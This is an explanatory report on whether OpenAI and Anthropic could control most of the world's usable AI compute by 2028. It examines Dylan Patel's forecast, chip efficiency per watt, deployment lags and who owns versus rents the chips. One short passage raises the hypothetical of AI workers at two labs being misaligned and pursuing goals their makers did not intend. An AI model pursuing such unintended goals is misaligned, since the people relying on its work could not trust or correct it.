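# Could a few frontier AI labs control most of the world's usable compute by 2028?

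## The forecast and the background it needs

Companies that develop artificial intelligence need huge numbers of specialized chips, first to train their models and then to run them for customers. The computing power of these chips is called "compute". OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two of its largest users, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that they own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. In August 2026 the chip analyst Dylan Patel forecast that the two companies would control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028.

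### Chips, operations and watts

An accelerator is a chip built for AI work. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processors, or GPUs. Google designs its own, called TPUs, and Amazon has one called Trainium. An AI model's computation is almost entirely multiplication and addition, so the obvious measure of an accelerator is how many of these operations it can perform per second. The unit is floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s, which Patel calls "flops".

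Accelerators differ so much in speed that counting them is a poor measure of total computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, therefore converts every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. It divides each chip's speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives as 1,979 trillion operations per second. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. These are theoretical peak speeds, and Epoch AI calls the measure an imperfect proxy for what chips do in practice. A lab with one million H100e could run dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time.

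The other common measure is electricity. A lab with one gigawatt (GW) of capacity can use equipment that draws a billion watts at full load. OpenAI reported 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, about what 1.5 million average American homes draw. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips the major manufacturers had sold by then would take about 30 GW to run at full load, roughly the peak demand of New York State. Dividing 1.9 by 30 would not give OpenAI's share, because the 30 GW includes power for cooling and the rest of the building, while OpenAI's figure most likely covers only the computing equipment.

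FLOP/s per watt also rises over time, because newer chips do more computation with the same power than older ones. Patel's argument relies heavily on this difference between new and old chips.

It also depends on the difference between a stock and a flow. The installed base is all the AI compute in operation on a given date, and additions are the compute that comes into operation during one year. Suppose a village has 100 bicycles and one family owns 10 of them. Over the next year the village buys 50 more, 25 of them for the family. The family bought half of the new bicycles but owns only 35 of the 150, or 23 percent. Recent purchases matter far more for AI chips, because sales have grown so fast that Epoch AI estimates the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the world's compute even if no chip ever wore out. Still, the two shares differ. Patel's percentages for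 2026 and 2027 are shares of additions, and his conclusion is about the installed base.

### What Patel forecast

Patel is the founder, chief executive and chief analyst of SemiAnalysis, according to the firm's own profile, *Dylan Patel*. Abram Brown's *How Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis Grabbed Sway in Silicon Valley* describes the firm as an influential AI newsletter and research business, and Patel as a hybrid of media, tech and investing. He made the forecast on 25 August 2026 in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, a long interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast with Dwarkesh Patel, who is no relation. The figures are conversational and slightly inconsistent. The labs' share of this year's new compute is "about a third" at one point and about 30 percent a few minutes later.

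He starts from the labs' size at the beginning of 2026, when he said OpenAI had 2 GW and Anthropic somewhat less. He said both would finish the year above 5 GW, and he put their combined share of the compute added in 2026 at about 30 percent. Based on contracts the labs have already signed, he expects that share to be 40 to 50 percent in 2027, reaching half by the end of the year. The world as a whole adds about 30 GW in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and roughly 70 GW in 2028.

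Patel's forecast then moves from watts to FLOP/s. By his figures, the accelerators now going into data centers (he named Nvidia's GB300, Google's TPUv7 and Amazon's Trainium3) deliver 3 to 5 times the performance per watt of the previous generation. A buyer whose capacity is mostly recent therefore has a bigger share of the world's computation than of its electricity. Patel predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would be "controlling most of the usable flops in the world" by late 2028 if the trend continued, and said he saw nothing stopping it.

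"Controlling" compute here means using it, and Patel says explicitly that others may build it and rent it to the labs. He also counts the chips that Amazon runs to serve Anthropic's models through Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models, because the sales count as Anthropic's revenue. Including such capacity is a judgment call, and Epoch AI thinks it may change estimates of the two labs' compute by 10 to 25 percent.

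Patel thinks two tenants get so much of the new supply because they can pay more for it. A year's use of a megawatt (a thousandth of a gigawatt) of compute has tended to cost $10 million to $15 million, while Anthropic's revenue has gone as high as $50 million per megawatt. A company that can earn that much per megawatt can outbid nearly everyone else for more. An owner of data centers with a weaker AI business, such as SpaceX, may do better by renting out the data centers than by using them.

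Taken apart, the forecast has six premises:

1. OpenAI and Anthropic together take about 30 percent of the compute added in 2026.
2. They take 40 to 50 percent of it in 2027, and no smaller a share in 2028. (Patel implies the second half of this when he extends the trend.)
3. The world adds about 30, 50 and 70 GW in the three years.
4. A watt of new capacity delivers 3 to 5 times the computation of a watt from the previous generation.
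5. The labs keep earning enough per megawatt to outbid other users, and the owners of data centers are willing to sell to them.
6. Neither regulation nor a shortage of capital breaks the trend before the end of 2028.

A higher figure, which is easy to confuse with the forecast, also came up in the interview. Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that if each of the two labs kept tripling its capacity every year, each would pass 50 GW by the end of 2028. Together they would have about 100 GW, out of a little over 200 GW worldwide. Dylan Patel called this a very aggressive goal. The labs would have to take 70 to 80 percent of all the capacity added in 2028, and he wondered whether Google, Meta or Amazon would part with that much. To get it, the labs might have to pay $25 million, $30 million or even $50 million per megawatt. Even at 100 GW, they would have only about half of the world's capacity in watts,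 which is one reason it matters that the original claim is about flops. That claim could still be true if the labs fell well short of 100 GW.

Patel said he saw nothing in the way, but he went on to describe several obstacles. His main worry was that regulators or the labs' own safety decisions might keep the labs from selling their best models. Revenue per megawatt would then stall, which would weaken the labs' ability to outbid others. He also mentioned state-level resistance to data centers and the trillions of dollars of borrowing that the construction requires.

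### Two earlier forecasts

Well before Patel spoke, forecasters expected compute to concentrate, though less sharply. Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) covers the hardware side of *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid AI progress published in April 2025. Dean projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25 times a year, reaching 100 million H100e by December 2027, and that the leading company's share of it would grow about 1.5 times a year. Multiplied together, these rates give the leader 3.4 times as much compute each year. Dean expected each of the two or three largest developers to have 15 to 20 percent of the world's compute by the end of 2027, up from 5 to 10 percent in early 2025.

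Dean's breakdown, which assumes for illustration that OpenAI stays in the lead, gives OpenAI 20 percent and Anthropic 11 percent at the end of 2027, or 31 percent for Patel's two labs combined. Adding Dean's figures for xAI and for the frontier AI work inside Google and Meta brings the total to about 65 percent. Dean did foresee a few developers holding a majority, but it took five developers to reach it, with Google's well ahead of Anthropic.

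Dean's projection for the end of 2025 was close to Epoch AI's later estimate. Dean projected 18 million H100e worldwide, using a slightly different conversion from Epoch AI's, and Epoch AI estimated that about 20 million had been sold, of which perhaps 16 million were running. Dean's electricity forecast looks low beside Patel's figures. Dean projected 62 GW for all the world's AI data centers at the end of 2027, but Patel's additions for 2026 and 2027 alone total 80 GW.

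Three months before Patel's interview, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) was more cautious. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15 to 20 percent of operating compute at the end of 2025, and thought that even the five best-supplied developers had less than half. But OpenAI and Anthropic were adding compute faster than the industry as a whole, and their revenue and funding were growing fast enough to pay for more, so Epoch AI expected that they might capture a much larger share within a few years. It gave no date for a majority. In its one illustration, which it called naive, the two labs go from 20 percent to 40 percent in two and a half years. Counting from May 2026, they would reach 40 percent in late 2028.

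So Epoch AI and Patel agree on the direction but not the speed. Spending since then at least fits the direction. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year.

### Why it matters who has the compute

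Compute limits how many experiments a lab can try, how large a model it can train, and how many copies of that model it can run at once. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) calls compute growth a crucial ingredient in improving AI capabilities, and tracks the leading developers separately for that reason. If two companies had most of the world's compute, they would decide how most AI chips are used, and everyone else would share the rest.

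Dwarkesh Patel put the worry in terms of labor. By his rough numbers, compute at the leading labs grows by a factor of 4 to 5 each year while the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3, so the number of AI workers a lab can run rises about tenfold each year. Within a few years, AI workers at two firms could be doing most of the world's work. If those systems were misaligned, meaning that they pursued goals their makers did not intend, the misalignment would affect most of that work. If they were perfectly obedient, a handful of executives would have a great deal of power.

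A lab's capability isn't proportional to its share of compute, and the best evidence for this comes from Dylan Patel himself. He said the leading Chinese labs, except ByteDance, have at most 100 to 200 megawatts each, yet their models don't look far behind to the public. He also estimated that Anthropic's main initial training run for its Mythos model used less than 200 megawatts for about two months, though the company had gigawatts available. By his breakdown, a lab uses about 50 percent of its compute for research experiments, 10 percent for developing the actual models and 40 percent for inference, which means running finished models to produce answers. A rival with a small fraction of the world's chips can therefore still train a strong model, but it would have much more trouble running as many experiments or serving as many customers as the big labs. Patel also expects the training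 runs themselves to take a larger share of compute as AI automates more of the research.

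## What usable compute means and how much more a new watt delivers

The forecast is about "usable flops", and the answer depends on what both words mean. Compute is usable if the chips are in place, have power and are good at the work in question. "Flops" is harder to define because a chip's peak speed, training speed, text output and electricity use don't rise at the same rate from one generation to the next. Patel's claim of 3 to 5 times more performance per watt is too high on the most common measure, about right on another, and much too low in some tests of inference.

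### Peak speed, training speed, tokens and watts

Peak FLOP/s is the easiest figure to find, because chipmakers publish it. It depends on precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Halving the precision roughly doubles the speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The H100's peak is 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and about half that on 16-bit ones. Nvidia's newer B200 reaches 9,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. That is 4.5 times the H100's 8-bit figure, but a factor of two comes from using 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones. H100-equivalents avoid this problem by using 8-bit speeds, though Epoch AI uses 16-bit speeds for chips with no 8-bit mode.

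Chips don't reach their peak speed in training because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Well-optimized training runs typically achieve 35 to 50 percent of the peak, and less careful ones can achieve as little as 10 to 20 percent. A skilled lab can therefore get two or three times as much training out of the same hardware as an unskilled one.

Inference depends more on memory. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the simplest case, the chip has to read all of the model's parameters (the numbers that the model learned in training) from memory for each new token. A model with 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so one pass through the model takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token, two operations per parameter, takes only 0.07 milliseconds.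 With a single user, the chip would spend about 300 times as long reading as calculating. Operators reduce this imbalance by generating tokens for many users in the same pass. But each user's conversation also takes up memory, and the model leaves only 10 of the H100's 80 gigabytes free.

Peak speed can be misleading here. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so each counts as 1 H100e. But the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and reads 4.8 terabytes per second. It would read the same model 1.4 times as fast and leave seven times as much memory for conversations. Switching to 4-bit numbers would help either chip, because the model would shrink to 35 gigabytes and take half as long to read.

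The largest models don't fit on one chip. Operators split them across many chips, which must exchange results for every token, so the links between chips can become the bottleneck. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models the trade-off between the cost of a token and the speed at which one user receives tokens, given limits on arithmetic, memory bandwidth (how fast a chip reads its memory), network bandwidth and latency (the delay in each exchange). A fleet therefore has no single figure for tokens per second, because serving each user faster means producing fewer tokens in total, at a higher cost per token.

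Memory and links matter even more for AI agents, which use tools to work through long tasks. An agent's session grows with every step, and the system has to keep the session's stored state available. SemiAnalysis explains that long sessions strain the chips' fast memory, so operators move some of this data to slower memory or disks and fetch it back when the agent needs it.

Watts can be counted in several ways. The GB200, the version of the B200 that Nvidia sells in large racks, is rated at 1,200 W. Adding its share of the rest of the server brings this to 1,833 W, and Epoch AI adds about 14 percent for other computing equipment, which gives 2,090 W of IT power. Cooling and the rest of the building multiply that by 1.1 to 1.7. These figures are all maximums. Nvidia's chips tend to draw only 45 to 60 percent of their rated power while generating tokens, because much of the arithmetic hardware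 is idle.

### The claim, chip by chip

The table below compares 8-bit peak speed with IT power. The Nvidia power figures are from Epoch AI, which also estimated the power of Trainium2 because Amazon hasn't published it.

| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed (H100e) | IT power per chip (W) | H100e per MW | Relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 1,453 | 690 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2.53 | 2,090 | 1,210 | 1.8 |
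| Nvidia GB300 | 2.53 | 2,220 | 1,140 | 1.7 |
| Google TPUv7 | 2.3 | 1,740 (assumed) | 1,320 | 1.9 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 | 871 | 754 | 1.1 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 1.27 | 871 (assumed minimum) | at most 1,460 | at most 2.1 |

Two of the power figures in the table are assumptions. The table assumes that the TPUv7 chip is rated at 1,000 W, which Epoch AI gives as typical for an AI chip, and that its ratio of IT power to chip power is the same as the GB200's. To deliver 3 times as much compute per watt as an H100, a TPUv7 could use only about 1,110 W in total, barely half as much as a GB200. Amazon specifies 2.52 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second for Trainium3, almost twice the speed of Trainium2. The table assumes that Trainium3 needs no more power than Trainium2, but even with that generous assumption it would deliver only 1.9 times as much compute per watt.

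So none of the three chips that Patel named reaches 3 times on this measure. The GB300 is slightly worse than the GB200 because it draws more power and Nvidia rates both at the same 8-bit speed. Counting only the chips' rated power would reduce Nvidia's gain further, making the GB200 about 1.5 times as efficient as the H100, because H100 servers use relatively more power for everything around the chip.

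The longer trend is similar. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips puts the efficiency gain at roughly 40 percent a year, but it also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, or 29 percent a year. At those rates, a threefold gain takes about 3.3 to 4.3 years. Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about 3 times as much computation per watt as its A100 from 2020, but that gain took two chip generations, with the H100 in between.

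OpenAI's fleet is a useful check because it reflects what one of the two labs actually installed. Epoch AI found that OpenAI tripled its power capacity in 2025 while its compute grew about fourfold. If OpenAI started with one unit of each, it added two units of power and about three of compute, so each new watt delivered about 1.5 times as much compute as an old one. Some of the chips it added were still of the H100's generation, so capacity built only with newer chips would deliver somewhat more compute per watt.

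### Where 3 to 5 times does hold

Patel's range fits well if the new chips use 4-bit numbers and the old ones use 8-bit numbers. The H100 has no 4-bit mode. The GB200 is twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8, which raises its performance per watt to 3.5 times the H100's. Nvidia specifies about 15 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second for the GB300, which makes it 5 times as efficient as the H100. Patel may or may not have had this comparison in mind.

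Whether the comparison is fair depends on the work. If a lab can run a model on 4-bit numbers without making the model noticeably worse, the lab gets 3.5 to 5 times as much arithmetic per watt. If it needs 8 bits, as it might for some training, it gets 1.7 or 1.8 times as much. The industry can't repeat this gain many times, because AI developers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower. Patel's forecast runs to the end of 2028, so the chips of 2027 and 2028 will have to become more efficient in other ways.

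Tests of inference show much larger gains per watt. AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, replays recorded sessions of AI agents writing code. The sessions grow past 100,000 tokens, though each reply is often a few hundred tokens long. The score is the number of agents a system can serve at once while meeting targets for speed and response time. Participants can use the same optimizations as commercial services, such as keeping the processed conversation in memory instead of processing it again at each step. NVIDIA reported that the GB300 served up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200 on this benchmark, and credits the very fast links shared by 72 GB300 chips.

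SemiAnalysis, Patel's own firm, found even bigger differences in its inference tests. The GB300 reached up to 65 times the performance of a well-optimized H100 system when both ran at 8 bits, and up to 100 times when the GB300 ran at 4 bits. Even if these figures are per chip, most of the advantage would remain per watt, because the GB300 needs only about 1.5 times as much power as the H100.

*Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) also reported a large gain for Nvidia's next-generation system, Vera Rubin, which handled up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as the GB300. Nvidia measured this itself by replaying coding sessions.

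These results are all "up to" figures, and the ratio depends on how fast customers want answers. At a speed the old system can barely manage, it serves only a few users at once, so the new system's advantage looks enormous. At a slower speed, the old system can serve many more users and the ratio shrinks. The tests also involve very large models and long sessions, where memory and links matter most. They're good evidence that 3 to 5 times is too low for some of the labs' most valuable work, but the average watt of new capacity doesn't do 20 or 65 times as much as an old one.

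Rental prices suggest the same caution. In August 2025, a survey by SemiAnalysis that Epoch AI cites put the hourly price at $1.30 for an H100, $1.60 for an H200, $3.30 for a GB200 and $3.96 for a GB300. Divided by the chips' IT power, this comes to the following prices for a megawatt over a full year:

| Chip | Yearly rent per MW | Relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $7.8 million | 1.0 |
| H200 | $9.6 million | 1.2 |
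| GB200 | $13.8 million | 1.8 |
| GB300 | $15.7 million | 2.0 |

Customers were paying twice as much for a megawatt of GB300s as for a megawatt of H100s. If GB300s had been 20 times as useful per watt for most of them, it's hard to see why they would have kept renting H100s at half the price. They did value memory, since they paid 23 percent more for an H200 than for an H100, which has the same peak speed but less memory. But these prices are a year older than Patel's forecast, and agents have become more important since.

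Performance per dollar ranks the chips very differently. Trainium2 delivers only slightly more performance per watt than the H100, but Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on it in late 2025 bought 4.4 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100 or H200. Amazon designs Trainium itself, so it doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin.

The labs' chips are newer on average than the world's, so their share of compute depends on how it is measured, although efficiency alone can't raise that share above their share of the newest chips. Their share is slightly higher in 8-bit FLOP/s than in watts, and higher still in 4-bit arithmetic or agent work. The labs don't all gain equally, because OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips, while about half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 was Trainium2, which is only about 1.1 times as efficient as the H100.

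### The Inference Performance Index

A better measure for the forecast would average over all the world's chips and account for inference. In one approach, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world could produce if every chip ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The result depends on the model and on the length of the text.

Epoch AI has since developed a more general measure, the Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by their memory and their communication with other chips as well as by FLOP/s (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). It would therefore distinguish an H100 from an H200, which H100e can't do. Epoch AI developed the index because inference can improve much more than raw speed suggests (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

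Li then combined the index with chip sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold, so the average H100e had become almost 1.8 times as good at running agents.

This average understates how much better the new chips are, because it includes all the old ones. If both growth figures describe the total stock and nobody scrapped any chips, the world added 1.6 units of 8-bit compute for every unit it had at the start of the year, and 3.6 units of inference capacity for every unit it had. A new H100e would then do 2.25 times as much agent work as an old one. New chips also provide about 1.2 times as many H100e per megawatt as the Nvidia fleet of late 2025, for which Epoch AI uses 945. A watt of new chips would therefore deliver about 2.7 times as much agent work (2.25 × 1.2).

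That's close to the bottom of Patel's range, but it's measured against a higher baseline. The fleet of late 2025 already included many GB200s, while Patel was comparing new chips with the previous generation. Against H100s alone, the gain would probably be above 3 times. So 3 to 5 times is a reasonable estimate for inference across the whole industry.

But the index covers only inference, not training. By Patel's breakdown, a lab uses only about 40 percent of its compute to serve customers. Research experiments also generate many tokens, so inference's total share is higher than that, but a good part of a lab's work still depends mainly on arithmetic. For that part, 1.7 or 1.8 times is the better figure.

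Software also complicates hardware comparisons. SemiAnalysis tested chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in selling AI chips to other companies. It found them competitive with Nvidia's when it turned on only some of the usual inference optimizations, but not when it used all three of the main ones that AI labs use. SemiAnalysis blamed AMD's software, not its chips. Meta gets about 20 percent of its compute from AMD, so a count based on chip specifications may overstate how much inference Meta can do. Correcting for this would slightly raise OpenAI and Anthropic's share, at least until AMD's software catches up.

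### Chips that are not running yet

Most estimates of the world's compute start from chip sales, but a chip can't be used until someone installs it. The deployment lag is the time between when a chip is sold and when it starts running. Epoch AI assumes a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters, with a middle estimate of one quarter.

When the stock of chips is growing fast, even a three-month delay between sale and operation leaves a large share of them waiting. If the number of chips sold to date triples every year, the number sold by three months ago is 3 to the power of −¼, or 76 percent, of today's total. About 24 percent of all chips ever sold would therefore be waiting, and with a six-month delay it would be 42 percent. Epoch AI's estimates for Google and Meta fall within this range, with 69 percent of Google's chips and 74 percent of Meta's in operation at the end of 2025, which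 leaves 31 and 26 percent waiting.

Including the waiting chips in the world total lowers the labs' share, because estimates of the labs' compute include only what they can use. A lab with 3 million H100e would have 15 percent of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025, but 19 percent of the roughly 16 million in operation. The difference shrinks as growth slows, but it could still decide whether the forecast comes true. If the stock only doubles each year, a one-quarter lag leaves 16 percent of chips waiting, so two labs with exactly half of the compute in operation would have only 42 percent of the compute sold, unless their own waiting chips were counted too.

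Sales estimates can also be wrong. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimated that Amazon had probably deployed 2 to 3 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. Amazon later disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million by early 2026. The midpoint of the estimate is higher by about 700,000 H100e, or 3 to 4 percent of the world total. Some of those chips may have been waiting to be installed, or the estimate may have been too high.

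Power shortages can make the lag much longer. If the local grid can't supply enough electricity, the chips stay in a warehouse, however efficient they are, and don't count as usable compute. Leaving them out raises the labs' share if they belong to companies that would have used them for their own products, and lowers it if they were meant for a campus that OpenAI or Anthropic had agreed to rent. Idle chips can still be included in a count of gigawatts under signed contracts, but not in a count of gigawatts in operation.

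### Old chips

It's less clear when to stop counting an old chip. In March 2025, Epoch AI found that leading chips were used to train the most capable models for a median of 3.9 years, measured from the chip's release to the publication of the last such model trained on it. Individual designs ranged from 2.3 to 4.5 years. The H100 came out in 2022, so by this measure its time at the frontier is ending about now.

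An H100 can still serve smaller models, run experiments or do work for companies that don't need the newest hardware. Its owner has already paid for it, so it makes sense to keep it running as long as it earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long contracts, so it keeps older chips for years too.

The main reason to retire a working chip early is a shortage of power. An owner who can't get more power can replace a megawatt of H100s with a megawatt of GB200s and get 1.8 times as much 8-bit compute. At August 2025 prices, the rent from that megawatt would rise from $7.8 million to $13.8 million a year, though the increase would have to cover the cost of the new chips.

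Retiring old chips raises the labs' share of compute, because the labs own a smaller share of old chips than of new ones. Suppose the world had 30 GW at the end of 2025 and adds 150 GW over the next three years, as Patel expects, and that the two labs end up with 81 of the 180 GW, or 45 percent. If everyone then scrapped all chips from before 2026, the world would lose 30 GW and the labs just under 4. The labs would have 77 of the remaining 150 GW, a narrow majority of 51 percent. The effect would be smaller if measured in FLOP/s or tokens, because old chips deliver less of either per watt.

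Companies are unlikely to scrap all their three-year-old chips while compute is scarce. Patel himself argues in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview that almost anyone can make money from a rack of GB300s by downloading a free model and selling access to it. An H100 earns less per watt, but customers will probably keep paying for old chips too if they want more tokens than the industry can produce.

### Phones, laptops and unusual chips

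Taken literally, "the world's flops" would include every phone, laptop and game console, many of which can run small AI models. Epoch AI's totals (You et al.) cover only the main AI chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so they exclude consumer devices.

Counting phones would, in theory, greatly reduce a lab's share of compute. Suppose that a billion phones each had a processor capable of 20 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Together they would provide about 10 million H100e, half as much as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. A lab with 15 percent of the compute from AI chips would have only 10 percent of the combined total.

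But those phones couldn't do a lab's work. A phone has a few gigabytes of memory, too little to hold a frontier model, and its connection to other phones is too slow for even a billion of them to train one together. It also has a small battery, and its owner is using it for something else. Leaving phones out is reasonable if "usable" means usable for training and running the most capable models, which is the compute OpenAI and Anthropic are competing for.

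The case for counting specialized data center chips is stronger. Groq, for example, builds memory into its chip instead of placing it alongside. The chip can move 150 terabytes of data per second, almost 19 times as much as a B200, but it would add nothing to a count of conventional high-speed memory. Such chips are clearly usable for inference, and counting them would lower the labs' share if other companies use most of them.

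## Who controls compute, and what the labs held at the end of 2025

A chip that Microsoft owns and OpenAI rents counts towards Microsoft's share of compute owned and OpenAI's share of compute used. Patel's forecast is about use, so it could come true even if the cloud companies still owned most of the world's compute.

### What owners and tenants can do

For as long as a chip works, its owner can use it, rent it to customers of their choice or leave it idle. Among the large independent AI developers, only Elon Musk's xAI owned most of the compute it used, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. SpaceX has since acquired xAI and rented some of that compute to Anthropic.

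A lab that rents chips can decide what to run on them until the contract ends. It can switch them between serving customers and research, and it can keep competitors from using them. Labs use this freedom heavily. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. That share is smaller than the 40 percent in Patel's breakdown.

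When the contract ends, the cloud company keeps the chips. It can offer the lab a new contract, find another tenant or use the chips itself. During the contract, the lab has payment obligations. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

The cloud companies that rent compute to the labs also compete with them. Anthropic warned in its prospectus, the document for investors that it published before selling shares to the public, that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic spent years building software that assigns its work to Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips at different cloud companies. The software makes it easier to leave one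 supplier, but it wouldn't help much if all of them wanted their chips back. Anthropic has also begun leasing data centers outside the big cloud companies, though its partners will still secure the buildings and the power.

Anthropic's spending shows how little it owns. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. That is about 5 percent of what it spent on compute in the same period.

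### Who the owners are

Five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's most recent figures. Epoch AI gave a lower share in a newsletter post on the same dataset, about two-thirds, up from about 60 percent.

Google owns the most compute, with about 5 million H100e, or a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its own TPUs account for almost 4 million of that. Chinese companies together own just over 5 percent of the world's total, not counting smuggled chips or compute they rent abroad.

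The hyperscalers don't publish lists of their chips, so these figures are estimates. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue. It then divides that revenue among the hyperscalers using analysts' estimates and the companies' own capital spending. It attributes about 21 percent of Nvidia's 2025 data center sales to Microsoft, 13 percent to Meta, and about 9 percent each to Amazon and Google. It also assigns every TPU to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon, which lifts the hyperscalers' share of all compute well above their share of Nvidia's sales.

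Counting every TPU as Google's will soon be inaccurate, because Broadcom, which supplies them, plans to sell some directly to outside customers such as Anthropic. The percentages also simplify ownership, because outside investors own part of some data centers and lenders may have a claim on the chips in others.

The hyperscalers rent some of their chips to customers, supply some to their own AI labs, and use the rest to run AI features in products such as search and advertising. A large owner can therefore have a fairly small frontier lab, and OpenAI can use more compute than most companies own. Epoch AI doesn't know which of the three uses takes the most chips.

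### When a cloud company runs a lab's model

Customers can buy access to Claude from Anthropic or through a cloud service such as Amazon's Bedrock. Anthropic said in April 2026 that more than 100,000 customers were running Claude on Bedrock. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models. Whether the chips behind these cloud services count as the lab's compute depends on who pays for them, who books the revenue and who decides what runs on them.

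Anthropic pays for the compute that runs Claude on other companies' clouds. It books everything customers pay as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI never paid for the compute that Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only its 20 percent share of Microsoft's sales of those models, and it has received no share since the two companies renegotiated in April 2026.

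It is harder to tell who decides how the chips are used when Anthropic's models run on Amazon's Bedrock. Anthropic sets the prices and is responsible for the service, but Amazon operates it, and Epoch AI notes that a lab may be unable to move such chips to research. Microsoft decides how to use the chips that run OpenAI's models on its cloud.

Epoch AI assigns chips to labs based on payments, so it includes the Bedrock chips in Anthropic's total and leaves the Microsoft chips out of OpenAI's. It estimates that adding the Microsoft chips would raise OpenAI's total by 10 to 25 percent, or about 440,000 H100e at the top of that range. The case for including them is now weak because OpenAI doesn't pay for them, control them, or earn a share of the sales. But they still run OpenAI's models, so someone worried about a flaw in those models spreading through the economy would want to count them.

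Epoch AI estimated that roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's total compute supported sales of Claude through cloud companies. It started from a report that Anthropic had paid these companies $360 million in revenue shares in 2025. It assumed that they kept 20 to 40 percent of each sale and inferred that their Claude sales totaled roughly $1 billion.

Anthropic's draft prospectus gives a much larger figure for sales through Amazon and Google, $2.16 billion in 2025, or 47 percent of Anthropic's revenue, as 龙 reported in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. The fees were about $351 million, close to what Epoch AI had assumed, but only 16 cents per dollar of sales. These sales made up 48 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

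So Epoch AI's 10 percent is probably too low. If serving customers takes at most a third of Anthropic's compute, and a dollar of sales needs the same compute whoever makes the sale, cloud sales used up to 16 percent of its compute in early 2026 (0.48 × 0.33). That is still within the 10 to 25 percent range. Some of these sales may run on chips that Anthropic does control, which would reduce the share of compute whose control is in doubt.

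The same choice affects revenue. OpenAI has told investors and employees that Anthropic's method inflates its revenue by billions of dollars, and Anthropic replies that it follows accounting rules. OpenAI estimates that its own method would have cut Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026 from $30 billion to $22 billion. Either method can give a sensible revenue per megawatt if it treats revenue and chips the same way. Counting Bedrock's sales but not its chips would overstate Anthropic's revenue per megawatt.

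### From 1.9 GW to 1.74 million H100e

No lab publishes a list of the chips it uses. OpenAI comes closest, because it has disclosed its power capacity, which Epoch AI converts into compute.

The first step is to interpret OpenAI's figure of 1.9 GW, which could be off by up to 50 MW because of rounding. Epoch AI assigns a 90 percent chance that the figure covers only computing equipment and a 10 percent chance that it also includes cooling and the rest of the building. It also allows for errors in OpenAI's own figure, leaning slightly upwards. Its central estimate after these adjustments is 1,950 MW.

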